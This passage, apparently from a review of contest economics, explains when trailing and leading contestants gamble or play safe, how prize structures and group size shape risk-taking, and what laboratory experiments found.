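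Favourites seem to have ignored the discouragement effect, since they chose high risk about as often when it should have discouraged the underdog as when it could not. But they had a good reason, because many underdogs put in low effort anyway. Under low risk, 45% of the underdogs facing these favourites did so, although high effort would have been the better choice. Among the favourites who chose low risk, 53% predicted low effort from the underdog. High risk could therefore do little more to discourage underdogs. Given how underdogs actually behaved, a favourite who put in high effort could expect to win about 61% of the time with low risk and 59% with high risk.

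The middle row is harder to defend. Of the players who chose low risk, 71% then chose high effort, and of those who chose high risk, about 73% chose low effort. Kräkel and colleagues think the low-risk group wanted to keep control of the outcome. They point to an earlier experiment by Petra Nieken, in which both players chose risk and again only about half chose the high level. The high-risk group earned more. Given what opponents did, a favourite could expect about 44 talers from high risk and low effort, and about 37 from low risk and high effort. But that difference is worth only 70 cents, which may have been too little for players to learn the better strategy in five paid rounds.

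Players did respond to risk once they saw it. In the discouragement treatment with the favourite as challenger, the share of underdogs working hard fell from 55% under low risk to 29% under high risk. The experiment therefore supports the theory's second stage better than its first. People work less when luck matters more, but many do not plan for this when they choose the risk.

### Overconfident contestants

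In the models so far, contestants know how good they are. Jacober and Santos-Pinto consider two equally able contestants who each overestimate their own output by the same amount. Each knows that the other is overconfident but believes that their own estimate is right, so both think they are the leader.

In this model, overconfidence may lead contestants to take less risk. Two equal contestants with accurate beliefs would both choose high risk to save effort. If each instead believes they are well ahead, both choose low risk to protect the imagined lead, and effort then has more effect on who wins.

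In Jacober and Santos-Pinto's numerical example, each contestant chooses low or high risk, which sets the standard deviation of their luck at 2 or 4. If each overestimates their output by less than about 0.93 units, both choose high risk and work a little less than accurate contestants would. If the error is between about 0.96 and 3.33 units, both choose low risk and work harder. At an error of one unit, their effort is 1.38, compared with 0.75 for accurate contestants. If the error exceeds 3.33 units, they still choose low risk but feel so secure that they work less.

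These results come from theory alone, and some depend on the order in which contestants choose risk and effort. Jacober and Santos-Pinto argue that nothing changes if contestants choose both at the same time. That seems wrong when contestants are only slightly overconfident. A slightly overconfident contestant gambles only because the rival will see the gamble and ease off. If the rival cannot see it, anyone who imagines even a tiny lead should choose the narrow spread. Hidden choices would therefore make overconfident contestants even more cautious.

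### When the simple prediction is safest

The rule that trailing contestants gamble and leaders play safe is most reliable when effort is fixed or already made. A hockey coach who removes the goalie in the last minutes doesn't expect either team to try less hard, so only the chances of winning matter. But when a firm chooses a technology years before it spends most of its research budget, its choice may also change how much its rivals spend.

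The prediction that leaders play safe is less reliable than the one that trailing contestants gamble. A leader may gamble to save effort or to make a rival give up, and has little reason not to when the lead is small. For a trailing contestant, saving effort and improving the chance of winning usually both favour taking more risk. A large risk taken by a leader early in a contest is therefore weaker evidence against the theory than one taken at the end.

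## How risk changes over the course of a long race

Contestants in a long race repeatedly choose how much risk to take, and each result changes their position for the next choice. A firm whose gamble fails this year can try again next year from further behind, while a firm whose gamble succeeds has a lead to protect.

Economists simplify such races by describing them with one number, the gap between the two contestants, which they call the state variable. A rule that chooses an action based only on the current gap, such as "gamble when behind and play safe when ahead", is called a Markov strategy. Under such a strategy, two firms that are level behave the same way whether they have always been level or one has just caught up. This leaves out psychological effects, such as the confidence of a firm that has just closed a large gap.

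### Racing to a deadline

The simplest long race ends at a fixed time, and risk has no effect on a contestant's average score. Ankirchner (2023), in *The role of correlation in diffusion control ranking games*, starts with one contestant who wants to finish above a fixed target. The score moves up and down at random, and at every moment the contestant chooses how widely, between a low rate σ₁ and a high rate σ₂. The best rule is to take as much risk as possible when below the target and as little as possible when above it. A contestant who starts level with the target then succeeds with probability

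σ₂ / (σ₁ + σ₂).

If σ₂ is three times σ₁, the chance of success is 75%, compared with 50% for a contestant who keeps to one level of risk throughout. Switching between the levels makes the final score negatively skewed. The contestant usually finishes a little above the target, but the average shortfall after a failure is three times the average margin after a success.

When two contestants with independent luck both follow this rule, their advantages cancel and each wins half the time from a level start. The trailing contestant always takes the high risk and the leader the low one, so a leader who is d points ahead with time T left wins with probability

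Φ(d / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)T)).

With σ₁ = 1, σ₂ = 2 and time measured in years, a one-point lead gives a 67% chance of winning when a year remains and 92% when about five weeks remain. The lead becomes more valuable as the deadline approaches, but neither contestant's rule changes.

The rule changes if the contestants' luck is strongly correlated, because the leader then copies part of the trailing contestant's risk, as in a single round. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* finds that contestants whose position is neither strong nor weak sometimes do best with a moderate spread rather than either extreme.

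### Why a large lead makes a firm cautious

Firms that compete through research often have no deadline, and they earn money throughout the race. *R&D Competition when Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral 2003) models an endless race of this kind, in which each firm chooses between a steady technology and a more variable one. It gives sufficient conditions for the leader to choose the steady technology and the laggard the variable one. Conditions are necessary because a laggard in this race, unlike in the usual sporting example, can still have something to lose. If it falls further behind, it may earn less and take longer to recover.

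An earlier paper, Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, shows why the laggard may gamble anyway. Two firms divide a fixed total profit in each period, and the firm with the better product gets more of it. Suppose that their positions are worth the following shares of all future profits:

| Position | Share of future profits |
|---|---|
| Two steps behind | 20% |
| One step behind | 30% |
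| Level | 50% |
| One step ahead | 70% |
| Two steps ahead | 80% |

Suppose each firm can take a gamble that moves it one step forward or one step back with equal chances. A firm one step ahead should refuse, because its chance of winning would become 80% or 50%, an average of 65%, which is worse than the 70% it has. A firm one step behind should accept, because its chance would become 50% or 20%, an average of 35%, which is better than the 30% it has.

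The values have this shape because a firm with a large lead already takes nearly all the profit, so extending the lead adds little and losing it would cost a lot. The laggard has little to lose by falling further behind and much to gain by catching up. Cabral proves this for leads large enough to give the leader all of the current profit, and for smaller leads under further assumptions.

In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (a 2004 working paper, published in a journal in 2007), Cabral and Anderson let the firms' total profit vary with the gap between them. The firms' choices affect only the variance of the gap, not its average movement. Patient firms play safe when they are far enough ahead and gamble when they are far enough behind.

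Patience matters because an impatient firm looks mainly at the next change in its profit. If one step forward would add $5 million a year and one step back would cost $1 million, such a firm would gamble even with a large lead. A patient firm also considers later years, when its rival may have caught up. Once its profit is close to the maximum, it has much more to lose in those years than to gain.

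Cabral and Anderson also give a condition under which both firms gamble when neither is far ahead. This can happen in a price war. Suppose two level firms undercut each other until each earns $1 million a year, but if one pulls far ahead, it earns $9 million and the other earns nothing. Each firm would then gain $8 million a year by pulling far ahead and lose only $1 million by falling far behind. Both therefore have reason to gamble, even though one will probably end up with nothing.

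A dominant firm then emerges quickly. If each firm's position varies with a standard deviation of one step a year, two firms that start level take eight years on average to move four steps apart. If both firms double that standard deviation, the average falls to two years. Heavy risk-taking by two closely matched firms is therefore not evidence that either has misjudged its position. The firms also need not be trying to save effort, which was why both contestants gambled in the two-stage models.

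### Taking a different path from the leader

A laggard can also make the gap more variable by doing something different from the leader. In Cabral's 2000 model, each firm has a fixed research budget and chooses one of two paths in every period. If both choose the same path, they succeed or fail together, as two laboratories might if they tested whether the same ceramic carries electricity without resistance. The gap can change only when they choose different paths.

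When the paths are equally promising, the firms are in the same position as the contestants in the coin game, so each picks a path at random with equal chances. When one path is slightly better, the leader takes it more than half the time and the laggard less than half.

Using the values in the table above, suppose the better path moves a firm forward 60% of the time and the worse one 50%. In equilibrium, a leader one step ahead takes the better path 80% of the time and the laggard takes it 20% of the time. The leader therefore moves forward in 58% of periods and the laggard in 52%, so at these rates the gap grows by about one step every 17 periods.

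The laggard falls further behind on average because it gives up some progress for a better chance of closing the gap. Economists call this tendency for a lead to grow "increasing dominance". In most earlier models it arose because the leader worked harder, but in this model both firms spend the same amount.

The laggard will choose a different path from the leader only if that path is not too much worse. If the values in the table stayed the same and the better path succeeded more than two-thirds of the time, the laggard would take that path too. Both firms would then move together and the gap would not change. Cabral's proof covers only paths that are nearly equal in promise. It also requires that the results of two firms on the worse path be no more closely correlated than those of two firms on the better one, since otherwise the gap might shrink. With more than two firms, a leader cannot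 copy all its rivals at once, and Cabral expects the best strategy to be much more complicated.

In an older model, *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (1987), two firms must complete two stages of research, and each chooses both a research path and how much to invest. The follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two paths that need the same effort on average, while the leader invests more.

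A laggard may also choose an unusual path because it is cheaper. *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) considers firms that can use a standard method or a "crazy" one with a lower chance of success. The standard method becomes more expensive as a firm falls behind, because the firm must acquire knowledge and skills that the leader already has. The cost of the crazy method does not depend on the gap, so a firm that is far enough behind switches to it.

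Andrews's example is the work of Bednorz and Müller, two IBM researchers in Zurich who looked for superconductors among perovskite minerals in the 1980s, when most of the field favoured organic compounds. They found one that worked at 30 kelvin, far above the previous record. Neither was an expert in organic compounds, and learning that field would have taken them a long time. They may therefore have chosen perovskites because that research required the least effort from them, rather than as a gamble by outsiders with little to lose. Evidence that laggards choose unusual methods therefore cannot by itself confirm Cabral's explanation.

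The crazy method also affects firms that are not using it. In Andrews's model, making it cheaper leads distant followers to work harder, but it leads both firms to work less when they are close, because falling far behind now hurts a firm less and a large lead is less profitable.

### When the follower can quit

A firm that is losing a research race can stop paying for the research. If luck plays little part in the race, the contest may therefore end almost immediately. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that an arbitrarily small head start can be enough to make a rival give up, unless the rival has some way to jump ahead. If the leader can match every step the follower takes, the follower will never win and would only waste money by continuing.

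Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, gives the follower a way to catch up by gambling. The title is the name of a long, desperate throw in American football. Over a short time dt, a contestant's progress k changes by

dk = (1 + aπ)dt + aσdw.

The contestant chooses a = 0 for the safe move or a = 1 for the risky one. If time is measured in years, the safe move adds exactly one unit of progress a year. The risky move adds an average of 1 + π units a year, but its progress also varies with a random shock, dw, whose size depends on σ. If π is negative, the risky move is slower on average.

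Both contestants pay a running cost c while they stay in the race, and either may leave for good at any time. Only the contestant currently ahead can make the discovery, with probability λdt in each short period dt. The discovery ends the race, and the leader receives the whole prize, P.

The follower never plays safe in this race. If it did, the leader could also play safe, the gap would never change, and the follower would be paying to stay in a race it was certain to lose. So it gambles while the gap is small, and quits when its chance of catching up no longer justifies the cost of continuing.

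The leader's choice depends on the average return from the risky move. If π is zero or negative, the leader always plays safe. If π is high enough, the leader always gambles, since the extra progress is worth the added uncertainty. Between these cases, the leader plays safe with a small lead and gambles with a large one. The risky move has this moderate return when

0 < π/σ < ½√(r + λ) × f(φ),

where r is the rate at which contestants discount future money and φ = λP/c compares the prize money the leader can expect per year with the yearly running cost. The function f rises from 0 towards 1 as the race becomes more profitable:

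f(φ) = √(2φ(√(φ² + 8) + φ) − 8) / (√(φ² + 8) + φ).

If the prize is $100 million, the running cost is $45 million a year, the discovery rate λ is 0.9 a year and the discount rate r is 0.1, then φ is 2 and r + λ is 1. The numerator of f(φ) is about 3.72 and the denominator is about 5.46, so f(φ) is about 0.68. A risky move counts as moderate if π/σ is positive but below about 0.34.

The next table shows the solution to Liu's equations for this race when σ = 1. Gaps are given in months of safe progress needed to cover them.

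| Average yearly progress from the risky move (safe move = 1) | When the leader gambles | Gap at which the follower quits |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | never | 4 months |
| 0 | never | 6 months |
| 1 | never | 7 months |
| 1.2 | when more than about 4 months ahead | 9 months |
| 1.34 or more | always | 10 months |

In the fourth row, the leader gambles to force the follower out. The risky move is faster on average, so it tends to push the gap towards the point where the follower quits. A leader who is one month ahead could easily lose its position after a bad result, but one who is eight months ahead would probably keep it, and a good result could remove its only rival. Liu calls this a preemptive motive.

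This motive applies only to gambles that bring more progress on average than the safe move, and Liu predicts that a leader will turn down gambles with a worse average. The gambles a leader does take may still look reckless to an observer, because the firm is already winning.

The first row is harder to believe, because a follower less than four months behind takes the risky move even though, on average, it loses four years' worth of safe progress every year. The follower does this because it can gamble briefly and stop as soon as it draws level. Over a single day, the random part of the gamble typically shifts the follower's position by about 19 days of safe progress, while the average loss compared with playing safe is five days.

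Few research projects work like that. If the follower had to commit to this gamble for a whole year, it would expect to fall five more units behind, with a standard deviation of only one. It would have almost no chance of catching up and would do better to quit. Liu's result that a follower will accept *any* gamble therefore depends on the follower being able to gamble for very short periods. The weaker result, that a follower will accept a somewhat poor gamble when steady work cannot close the gap, is more likely to hold for real projects.

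A larger prize or a lower running cost keeps the follower in the race at wider gaps. A faster rate of discovery has opposite effects on the follower's decision to stay, because it makes the race more profitable but leaves less time to catch up.

Liu also asks how a sponsor should divide a fixed budget between winner and loser to get the discovery as soon as possible. In this version the follower can make the discovery too, but at a lower rate. Suppose the leader's rate is 0.6 a year, the follower's is 0.3, and each pays $30 million a year. With a budget of $60 million, the sponsor should give everything to the winner. With $80 million, it should divide the money almost equally, because both contestants then find it worthwhile to stay until the end. The average wait with both is about 13 months, compared with 20 months for the leader alone.

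### Which assumptions matter most

Cabral and Anderson's result requires firms to be patient, so it may not hold for a leader that is short of cash. If the leader needs a success this year to pay its debts, it would gamble even with a lead that a patient firm would protect.

When firms can quit a race, a leader can gamble to force a rival out, and the firms furthest behind leave. A study that includes only the firms still competing may therefore find many followers taking risks and miss those that quit because they were further behind.

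Whether risk reduces average progress also matters. In Ankirchner's race it does not, so a trailing contestant should gamble from the start. In Liu's race risk may reduce average progress, but the follower gambles anyway because the safe move involves no luck and cannot close the gap. If steady work could also bring a lucky breakthrough, a follower only slightly behind might do better to refuse a poor gamble.

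The follower can also delay taking risks if the race has a known end. A hockey team that is one goal down in the first period keeps its goalie on the ice because it has most of the game left to equalise by ordinary play. If a discovery by the leader could end the race at any moment, the follower can't count on having that time.

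## How prizes and the number of contestants change the amount of risk

Even contestants who are not behind can gain from a wider spread of possible results. If ten equally able people compete for one prize, an average result will almost never win, so each needs an unusually good one.

Suppose ten contestants compete for a single prize and their results follow the same bell curve, so each wins 10% of the time. If one contestant doubles the standard deviation of their results while keeping the same average, their chance of winning rises to about 24%. If they instead get exactly the average result every time, it falls to 0.2%. The effect reverses when nine of the ten receive the same prize and last place gets nothing. Doubling the standard deviation then lowers a contestant's chance of a prize from 90% to 76%, while getting the average result every time raises it to 99.8%.

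Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004) give the general rule in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*. When fewer than half of the contestants win, each should take as much risk as possible, because the score needed to win is usually above a contestant's average. When more than half win, the score needed is usually below that average, so each should take as little risk as possible. This holds however much risk the other contestants take.

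The rule also applies to correlated risks. When there are few winners, contestants should avoid gambles that succeed or fail together with everyone else's, because good luck that everyone shares doesn't move anyone up the ranking. When there are many winners, it is safer to choose gambles that are correlated with everyone else's.

Under the one-half rule, behaviour changes abruptly. In a contest of ten, raising the number of equal prizes from one to four would not change anyone's behaviour, but raising it from four to six would make all ten contestants switch from reckless to cautious. This happens because the rule covers only symmetric gambles, in which a chance of doing much better than average always comes with an equal chance of doing much worse.

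### Letting contestants choose any gamble

*Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) drops that restriction. Every contestant has the same average result, μ, and may choose any distribution of results with that average, as long as no result is below zero. Without this limit, a contestant could make a high score almost certain by accepting a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

Take a contest with n contestants and one prize. Let F(x) be the probability that a contestant scores below x. Someone who scores x wins if all n − 1 rivals score less, which happens with probability

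F(x)ⁿ⁻¹.

In equilibrium, this chance of winning must rise in a straight line as x rises, because otherwise contestants could win more often by changing their mixture of scores. If a score of 50 won more often than an even gamble between 0 and 100, they would replace such gambles with a certain 50. If it won less often, they would gamble between 0 and 100 instead of settling for 50.

A score of zero beats nobody, so the line starts at zero. Equal contestants each win 1/n of the time, and on a straight line the average chance of winning is the chance at the average score. A score of μ must therefore win with probability 1/n, which fixes the slope:

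F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ = x/(nμ), so F(x) = (x/nμ)^(1/(n−1)) for scores from 0 to nμ.

With two contestants, F(x) is x/(2μ), so every result between 0 and 2μ is equally likely. With ten, each contestant accepts an almost worthless result most of the time in return for an occasional excellent one. The best possible result is 10μ, but half of all results fall below about 2% of μ, and only 23% are better than μ.

If only the last of the ten loses, a contestant keeps the prize unless all nine rivals score more. The same steps then give

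F(x) = 1 − (1 − 9x/10μ)^(1/9).

Nobody now scores above about 1.11μ, and half of all results lie within 0.2% of that ceiling. About 77% of results are slightly better than μ. The rest are worse, and a few are very bad, because finishing last by a wide margin is penalized no more than finishing last narrowly.

| | Two contestants, one prize | Ten contestants, one prize | Ten contestants, only last place loses |
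|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible result | 2μ | 10μ | 1.11μ |
| Middle (median) result | μ | 0.02μ | 1.11μ |
| Standard deviation | 0.58μ | 2.06μ | 0.23μ |
| Average of the contest's best result | 1.33μ | 5.26μ | 1.11μ |

The last row shows why a sponsor might welcome the risk. If the sponsor will build only the best of ten designs, the single prize gives it a much better design, although most of the entries will be poor. But a sponsor who has to use all ten designs may prefer the scheme that punishes only last place.

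### How the shape of the prizes matters

The argument works for any set of prizes. What matters is how much each prize exceeds the bottom one, since every contestant receives at least the bottom prize. Fang and colleagues call this excess the real gain. In equilibrium, the result at any percentile of a contestant's distribution is

μ × (expected real gain at that percentile) / (average real gain).

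Scores are therefore high at percentiles where a contestant expects a large gain. If the prizes rise in equal steps, all results in the range are equally likely. If the steps grow towards the top (convex prizes), poor results are common and excellent ones rare, so the distribution of results has positive skewness. If the steps shrink towards the top, the distribution has negative skewness.

When all winners receive the same prize, the dividing line is still at half the contestants winning, but it now separates positive from negative skewness instead of maximum risk from none. When there are at least two winners and two losers, results cluster near both ends of the range.

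Fang and colleagues show that contestants take more risk whenever the real gains become more unequal. For a fixed number of contestants, the spread and skewness are greatest when the winner takes everything and smallest when only the last contestant loses. Making a prize scheme more convex raises both, but making it more unequal without making it more convex may raise only the spread. For example, changing prizes of $0, $1, $2 and $3 to $0, $0, $3 and $3 widens the spread but leaves the distribution symmetric.

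A sponsor can increase risk by making the prizes more equal. Suppose four contestants compete for prizes of $100, $200, $300 and $400, and the sponsor moves $75 from the top prize to the bottom one. The prizes become $175, $200, $300 and $325, and the standard deviation of results rises from 0.58μ to 0.64μ. Contestants have less to gain by coming first, but they also have less to lose by coming last, because the difference between third and fourth place has fallen from $100 to $25. The $100 difference between second and third place is now most of the $150 gap between the top and bottom prizes.

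Penalties for poor results can also reduce or increase risk-taking, depending on how many contestants they affect. Suppose the prizes are again $100, $200, $300 and $400, and the sponsor cuts the bottom prize to nothing. The standard deviation falls from 0.58μ to 0.50μ because contestants try harder to avoid last place. If the sponsor then cuts the next prize to nothing as well, the standard deviation rises to 0.75μ. Third place now pays nothing, so contestants gamble to reach the top two. A firm that wants less risk should therefore penalise only the worst performer.

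### Adding contestants

Adding contestants without adding prizes always widens the spread of each contestant's results. When a contest with one prize grows from two contestants to ten, the standard deviation rises from 0.58μ to 2.06μ. A sponsor who needs only one excellent result benefits from both the additional attempts and the greater risk each contestant takes.

Fang and colleagues also consider enlarging a contest without changing the share of winners, for instance from two contestants with one prize to 200 contestants with 100 prizes. The highest possible result stays at 2μ, but results move towards the two ends of the range. In a large contest, the score needed to finish in the top half is easy to predict. If results were still spread evenly, a contestant could aim just above the middle and win nearly every time, by accepting a score of zero the rest of the time. Everyone would do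 the same, so in equilibrium few results can lie near the middle. As the contest grows without limit, half of all results approach zero and the other half approach 2μ.

### An experiment in which students built their own gambles

Fang and colleagues tested these predictions on 336 students at Wuhan University. Each student placed 100 markers on scores from 0 to 50, and each marker added 1 percentage point to the chance of drawing that score. The markers' scores could add up to at most 900, so a student could choose a guaranteed score of 9 or any gamble with an average of 9. Students played 20 rounds in fixed groups and saw the others' scores after each round, but not their gambles. The researchers paid them for one round chosen at random.

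The table compares the theory with the gambles that the students built.

| Prizes, from last place to first | Standard deviation: theory | Standard deviation: observed | Skewness: theory | Skewness: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 370 | 10.2 | 9.2 | 1.06 | 0.40 |
| 10, 30, 90, 270 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 0.64 | −0.14 |
| 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.1 | 4.1 | −0.58 | −0.74 |
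| 10, 130, 130, 130 | 3.4 | 3.8 | −1.06 | −0.97 |
| 10, 370 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 10, 10, 10, 370, 370, 370 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 0 | −0.42 |

The five contests with four players fall in the predicted order on both spread and skewness. Eight of the ten pairs show statistically significant differences on both measures. The exceptions are the second and third rows and the fourth and fifth. As predicted, adding two contestants to a two-person contest for one large prize raised the standard deviation from 6.2 to 9.2 and turned the skewness positive.

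The theory predicts the size of the effects less well. Students took less risk than predicted in both four-player contests with convex prizes, and they favoured long shots only when the winner took almost everything. In the second row, the theory predicts clear positive skewness, but the observed skewness does not differ significantly from zero.

The results did not support the prediction about scale. Tripling the two-person contest to six players and three large prizes should have raised the standard deviation from 5.2 to 6.8, but the observed values were 6.2 and 6.0, which did not differ significantly. The six-player results did cluster slightly more, as predicted. But students in the two-person contest put 7% of their markers above the theoretical maximum of 18, compared with 3.5% in the larger contest, and these extreme scores widened the spread. Only 24 students played the two-person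 contest, so this was a weak test.

### When prizes also affect average output

Holding contestants' average performance fixed is a strong assumption, because larger rewards for coming first might also make them work harder. Kim and colleagues find that when contestants choose both effort and risk, giving the whole prize budget to the winner produces the highest expected effort and output for many different effort costs.

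Other prize schemes do not necessarily do worse. In an extension of their model, Fang and colleagues let contestants choose a hidden level of effort, where each further unit is more burdensome than the last. Effort depends only on the average real gain per contestant, so moving money from second place to first changes how much risk contestants take but not how hard they work.

In *Distributional Competition*, Whitmeyer (2026) lets contestants choose any distribution of scores at a cost and finds that more unequal prizes raise the average score as well as the risk. This result assumes that doubling a score at most doubles what it adds to the index on which the contestant's cost depends. If it exactly doubles that amount, more unequal prizes widen the spread of scores but leave the average unchanged. A sponsor can therefore be more confident that a winner-take-all prize will increase risk than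 that it will raise the average score.

### When to stop a gamble that loses money

In the models above, equal contestants can take risks without lowering their average result. In *Gambling in contests*, Seel and Strack (2013) instead study gambles that lose money on average, so a contestant who continues longer expects to lose more. Their example is a casino tournament in which players start with equal numbers of chips and whoever finishes with the most wins a prize. Each player decides when to stop without seeing how the others are doing, and must stop if they run out of chips.

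Stopping at once cannot be an equilibrium, even if the gamble loses chips on average and everyone would keep more by stopping. If all the others stop at their starting 100 chips, a player who continues until they have either 101 or none will reach 101 and win the prize about 99% of the time if the gamble is fair, and almost as often if it is slightly unfavourable. When the gamble is fair, the equilibrium is the one that Fang and colleagues found, with the starting number of chips in place of μ.

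A better gamble can lead to larger losses. Take two players with 100 chips each, in a game that typically moves a player's total by one chip a round. Seel and Strack's formula, which treats the total as changing continuously, gives these averages:

| Average loss per round | Average rounds played | Average chips at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 chips | 3,000 | 98.5 |
| 0.01 chips | 860 | 91.4 |
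| 0.1 chips | 15 | 98.5 |

Players lose the most on a moderately unfavorable gamble, which is good enough for them to continue but bad enough for the losses to add up. They soon abandon a very poor gamble, and they lose little on a nearly fair one even over thousands of rounds.

A player who starts with fewer chips takes more risk. If the gamble is fair and the players start with 50 and 100 chips, the player with 50 first plays until they have either 100 or nothing. They reach 100 half the time. They then play like the other player and have an even chance of winning, so they win a quarter of the contests overall.

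*Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (Nutz and Zhang, 2021) extends the model to prizes for any rank. It proves that contestants gamble longer on average when rewards are more unequal, whether the gamble gains or loses money. If the gamble loses money, more unequal rewards therefore lower the contestants' average result. The paper's formulas give the following figures for ten players who start with 100 chips and lose 0.01 a round on average.

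| Prize scheme | Average rounds played | Average chips at the end | Average for the top player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 5,300 | 47 | 166 |
| All but last place share equally | 175 | 98 | 105 |

With the single prize, contestants lose more than half of the chips, but the top result is better. Nutz and Zhang show that a winner-take-all scheme always gives the highest expected result for first place, even when the gamble loses money. A sponsor who instead wants the best expected result from fifth place out of ten in a fair gamble should pay equal prizes to the top seven.

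Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024), in *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, tested the two-person model on 240 students at Maastricht University. A number on each student's screen started at 15 and moved up or down by one every quarter of a second, and the student decided when to stop it. The student with the higher number won. The game had three versions, in which the chance of an upward move was about 49.6%, 47% and 34%. Over the last five contests, the average final numbers were 14.7, 12.9 and 14.7 respectively, so losses were greatest in the 47% version, as the theory predicts.

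The same students also played without an opponent. Their chance of a prize was then their final number divided by 30, so they should have stopped immediately. Yet in the middle version 79% kept going, compared with 82% in the contest, and their average final number was 12.7. The contest therefore cannot explain most of their gambling. Embrey and colleagues suggest that some people enjoy taking risks. That explanation weakens the evidence from Wuhan less, because enjoying risk would not make students take more of it when the prizes became more unequal.

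## Laboratory experiments on trailing, feedback and excessive risk

If students gamble even without an opponent, a high level of risk in a contest is weak evidence that the contest caused it. Laboratory researchers can test for this by giving similar people the same gamble under different conditions. They also set the odds and prizes, so they can calculate which choice gives the best chance of winning, and they know each contestant's exact rank when the contestant chooses. Researchers who study real contests usually have to estimate the odds, and often don't know what information the contestants could see.

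### Students who fell behind in an investment contest

In *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, a working paper that a journal published in 2014, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012) put 120 students at the University of Stavanger into groups of three for nine rounds. In each round, a student received 100 units and chose how many to invest in a lottery. The lottery paid a profit of 2.5 times the stake one time in three, and otherwise the student lost the stake, so each unit invested gained a sixth of a unit on average. Every student received 50 Norwegian kroner for taking part, and the student in each group with the most units after nine rounds also won 600 kroner, or about $108.

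Half of the students chose a new stake in every round and saw all three results afterwards. Among them, leaders invested 47 units on average and trailing students invested 68. The other half chose one stake for three rounds at a time. In this group, trailing students invested clearly more than leaders only in the last three rounds (77 units against 55). In the middle three rounds they invested less (45 against 62), though the difference was not statistically significant.

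Trailing students also invested more the further behind they were, but the effect was small. Among students who chose in every round, Eriksen and Kvaløy estimate that a leader invested 41 units less than a trailing student of the same sex who had made the same previous investment. A trailing student invested only 3.5 units more for every extra 100 units of deficit, or 12 units more among students who chose three rounds at a time. A weak effect of distance is to be expected here, because the gamble raised the average result and any trailing student therefore had reason to take it, however large the deficit.

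The main weakness is that students reached their positions partly through their own bets. The lottery lost two times in three, so students who bet more fell behind more often, and the trailing group may have contained more people who liked to gamble. Controlling for the previous stake reduces this problem but may not remove it. Nieken and Sliwka avoided it by giving one contestant a head start, and the trailing students in their experiment also tended to take more risk.

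Eriksen and Kvaløy mainly wanted to know how seeing results more often affects the risks people take. Another 160 students played the same lottery without opponents and kept what they earned. They invested 49 units when they chose in every round and 59 when they chose three rounds at a time. The usual explanation is that losses hurt people more than equal gains please them. A single bet loses two times in three, but three equal bets lose money overall only if all three fail, which happens 30% of the time.

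In the contest the pattern reversed. Over the first six rounds, students invested 56 units with frequent feedback and 47 without it. The gap disappeared in the last three rounds, and over all nine it was not significant once the researchers accounted for each student making several decisions.

This reversal is hard to explain if students were calculating their chances of winning. Suppose that they treat each decision as a separate contest and that two of the three students invest nothing. In a single round, the third student wins a third of the time, with or without a bet. If that student bets the same amount in each of three rounds, one successful bet is enough to finish ahead, and the chance of at least one success is 70%. Infrequent feedback should therefore have led to *more* risk. Eriksen and Kvaløy suggest that people dislike being behind, and so avoid committing to three bets that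 might leave them far behind. They offered this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it separately.

### When a gamble lowers the chance of winning

A gamble that is poor on average can still be rational in a contest. For the contestant, it is excessive only if a safer choice would have given a better chance of a prize. An employer or sponsor may object even to a rational gamble, because they bear the loss when it fails.

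Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, designed a contest in which every bet was excessive. They told 192 students to expect 15 separate rounds, each starting with 100 units. Students could bet any part of the 100 units on a lottery that had a 20% chance of returning four times the stake and otherwise returned nothing. In each group of four, the student with the most units at the end of the round won 100 kroner, and the computer broke ties at random.

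If nobody bets, each student wins 25% of the time. If only one student bets, that student wins only when the lottery pays, 20% of the time. If three students bet, the one who bets nothing wins whenever all three lose, 51% of the time. Betting nothing is the best choice whatever the others do and whatever the student's attitude to risk.

The same lottery would be a sensible gamble for someone who was behind. If three rivals had 100 units each and didn't bet, a student who started with 90 would certainly lose without betting, but would win 20% of the time by staking four units or more. In this experiment, though, everyone started each round level, so no student had that reason to bet.

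The researchers varied the size of the group and whether students learned the winner's total after each round.

| Version | Average bet | Bets of zero, all rounds | Bets of zero, round 1 | Bets of zero, round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, no news of the winner | 18 | 63% | 35% | 75% |
| Four players, no news of the winner | 37 | 28% | 20% | 28% |
| Four players, winner's total announced | 50 | 20% | 7% | 34% |
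| As above, but the lottery returns ten times the stake | 52 | 18% | 11% | 21% |

In the third version, fewer than one student in ten began with the best strategy. Some learned it later, but others moved further from it. Students who never bet zero raised their average bet from 67 units in the first five rounds to 81 in the last five.

News of the winner's total probably misled the students. If all four bet, at least one wins the lottery in 59% of rounds, so the announced total usually comes from a successful bet, and nobody hears about the failed ones. The researchers estimate that in the third version, a winning total of 400 instead of 100 raised the other students' next bets by about 15 units. The announcements could also help, since students who saw a winner finish with exactly 100 units were more likely to bet nothing in the next round.

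Eriksen and Kvaløy conjecture that many people take risks in contests by rule of thumb. Stories and proverbs connect success with boldness, and people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples. In support, they note that a much larger lottery payout hardly changed the average bet, so students do not seem to have confused collecting units with winning the prize. But 54% of students never bet zero with the larger payout, compared with about 26% with the smaller one, so the larger payout may have tempted some of them.

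The rule of thumb is also reasonable in general. With six contestants instead of four, each would win only 17% of the time if nobody bet, and a student who bet alone would raise their chance to 20%. People who have learned from larger contests that winners take risks may have applied that rule to a contest too small for it to work.

The comparison between pairs and groups of four is harder to interpret than the one about feedback, because the mistake of betting is easier to notice in a pair. If nobody else bets, betting lowers a student's chance of winning from 50% to 20% in a pair, but only from 25% to 20% in a group of four. The experiment also had no version without an opponent, so it shows that features of a contest can increase excessive betting, but not how much the same students would have bet alone.

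### More rivals and sharper competition

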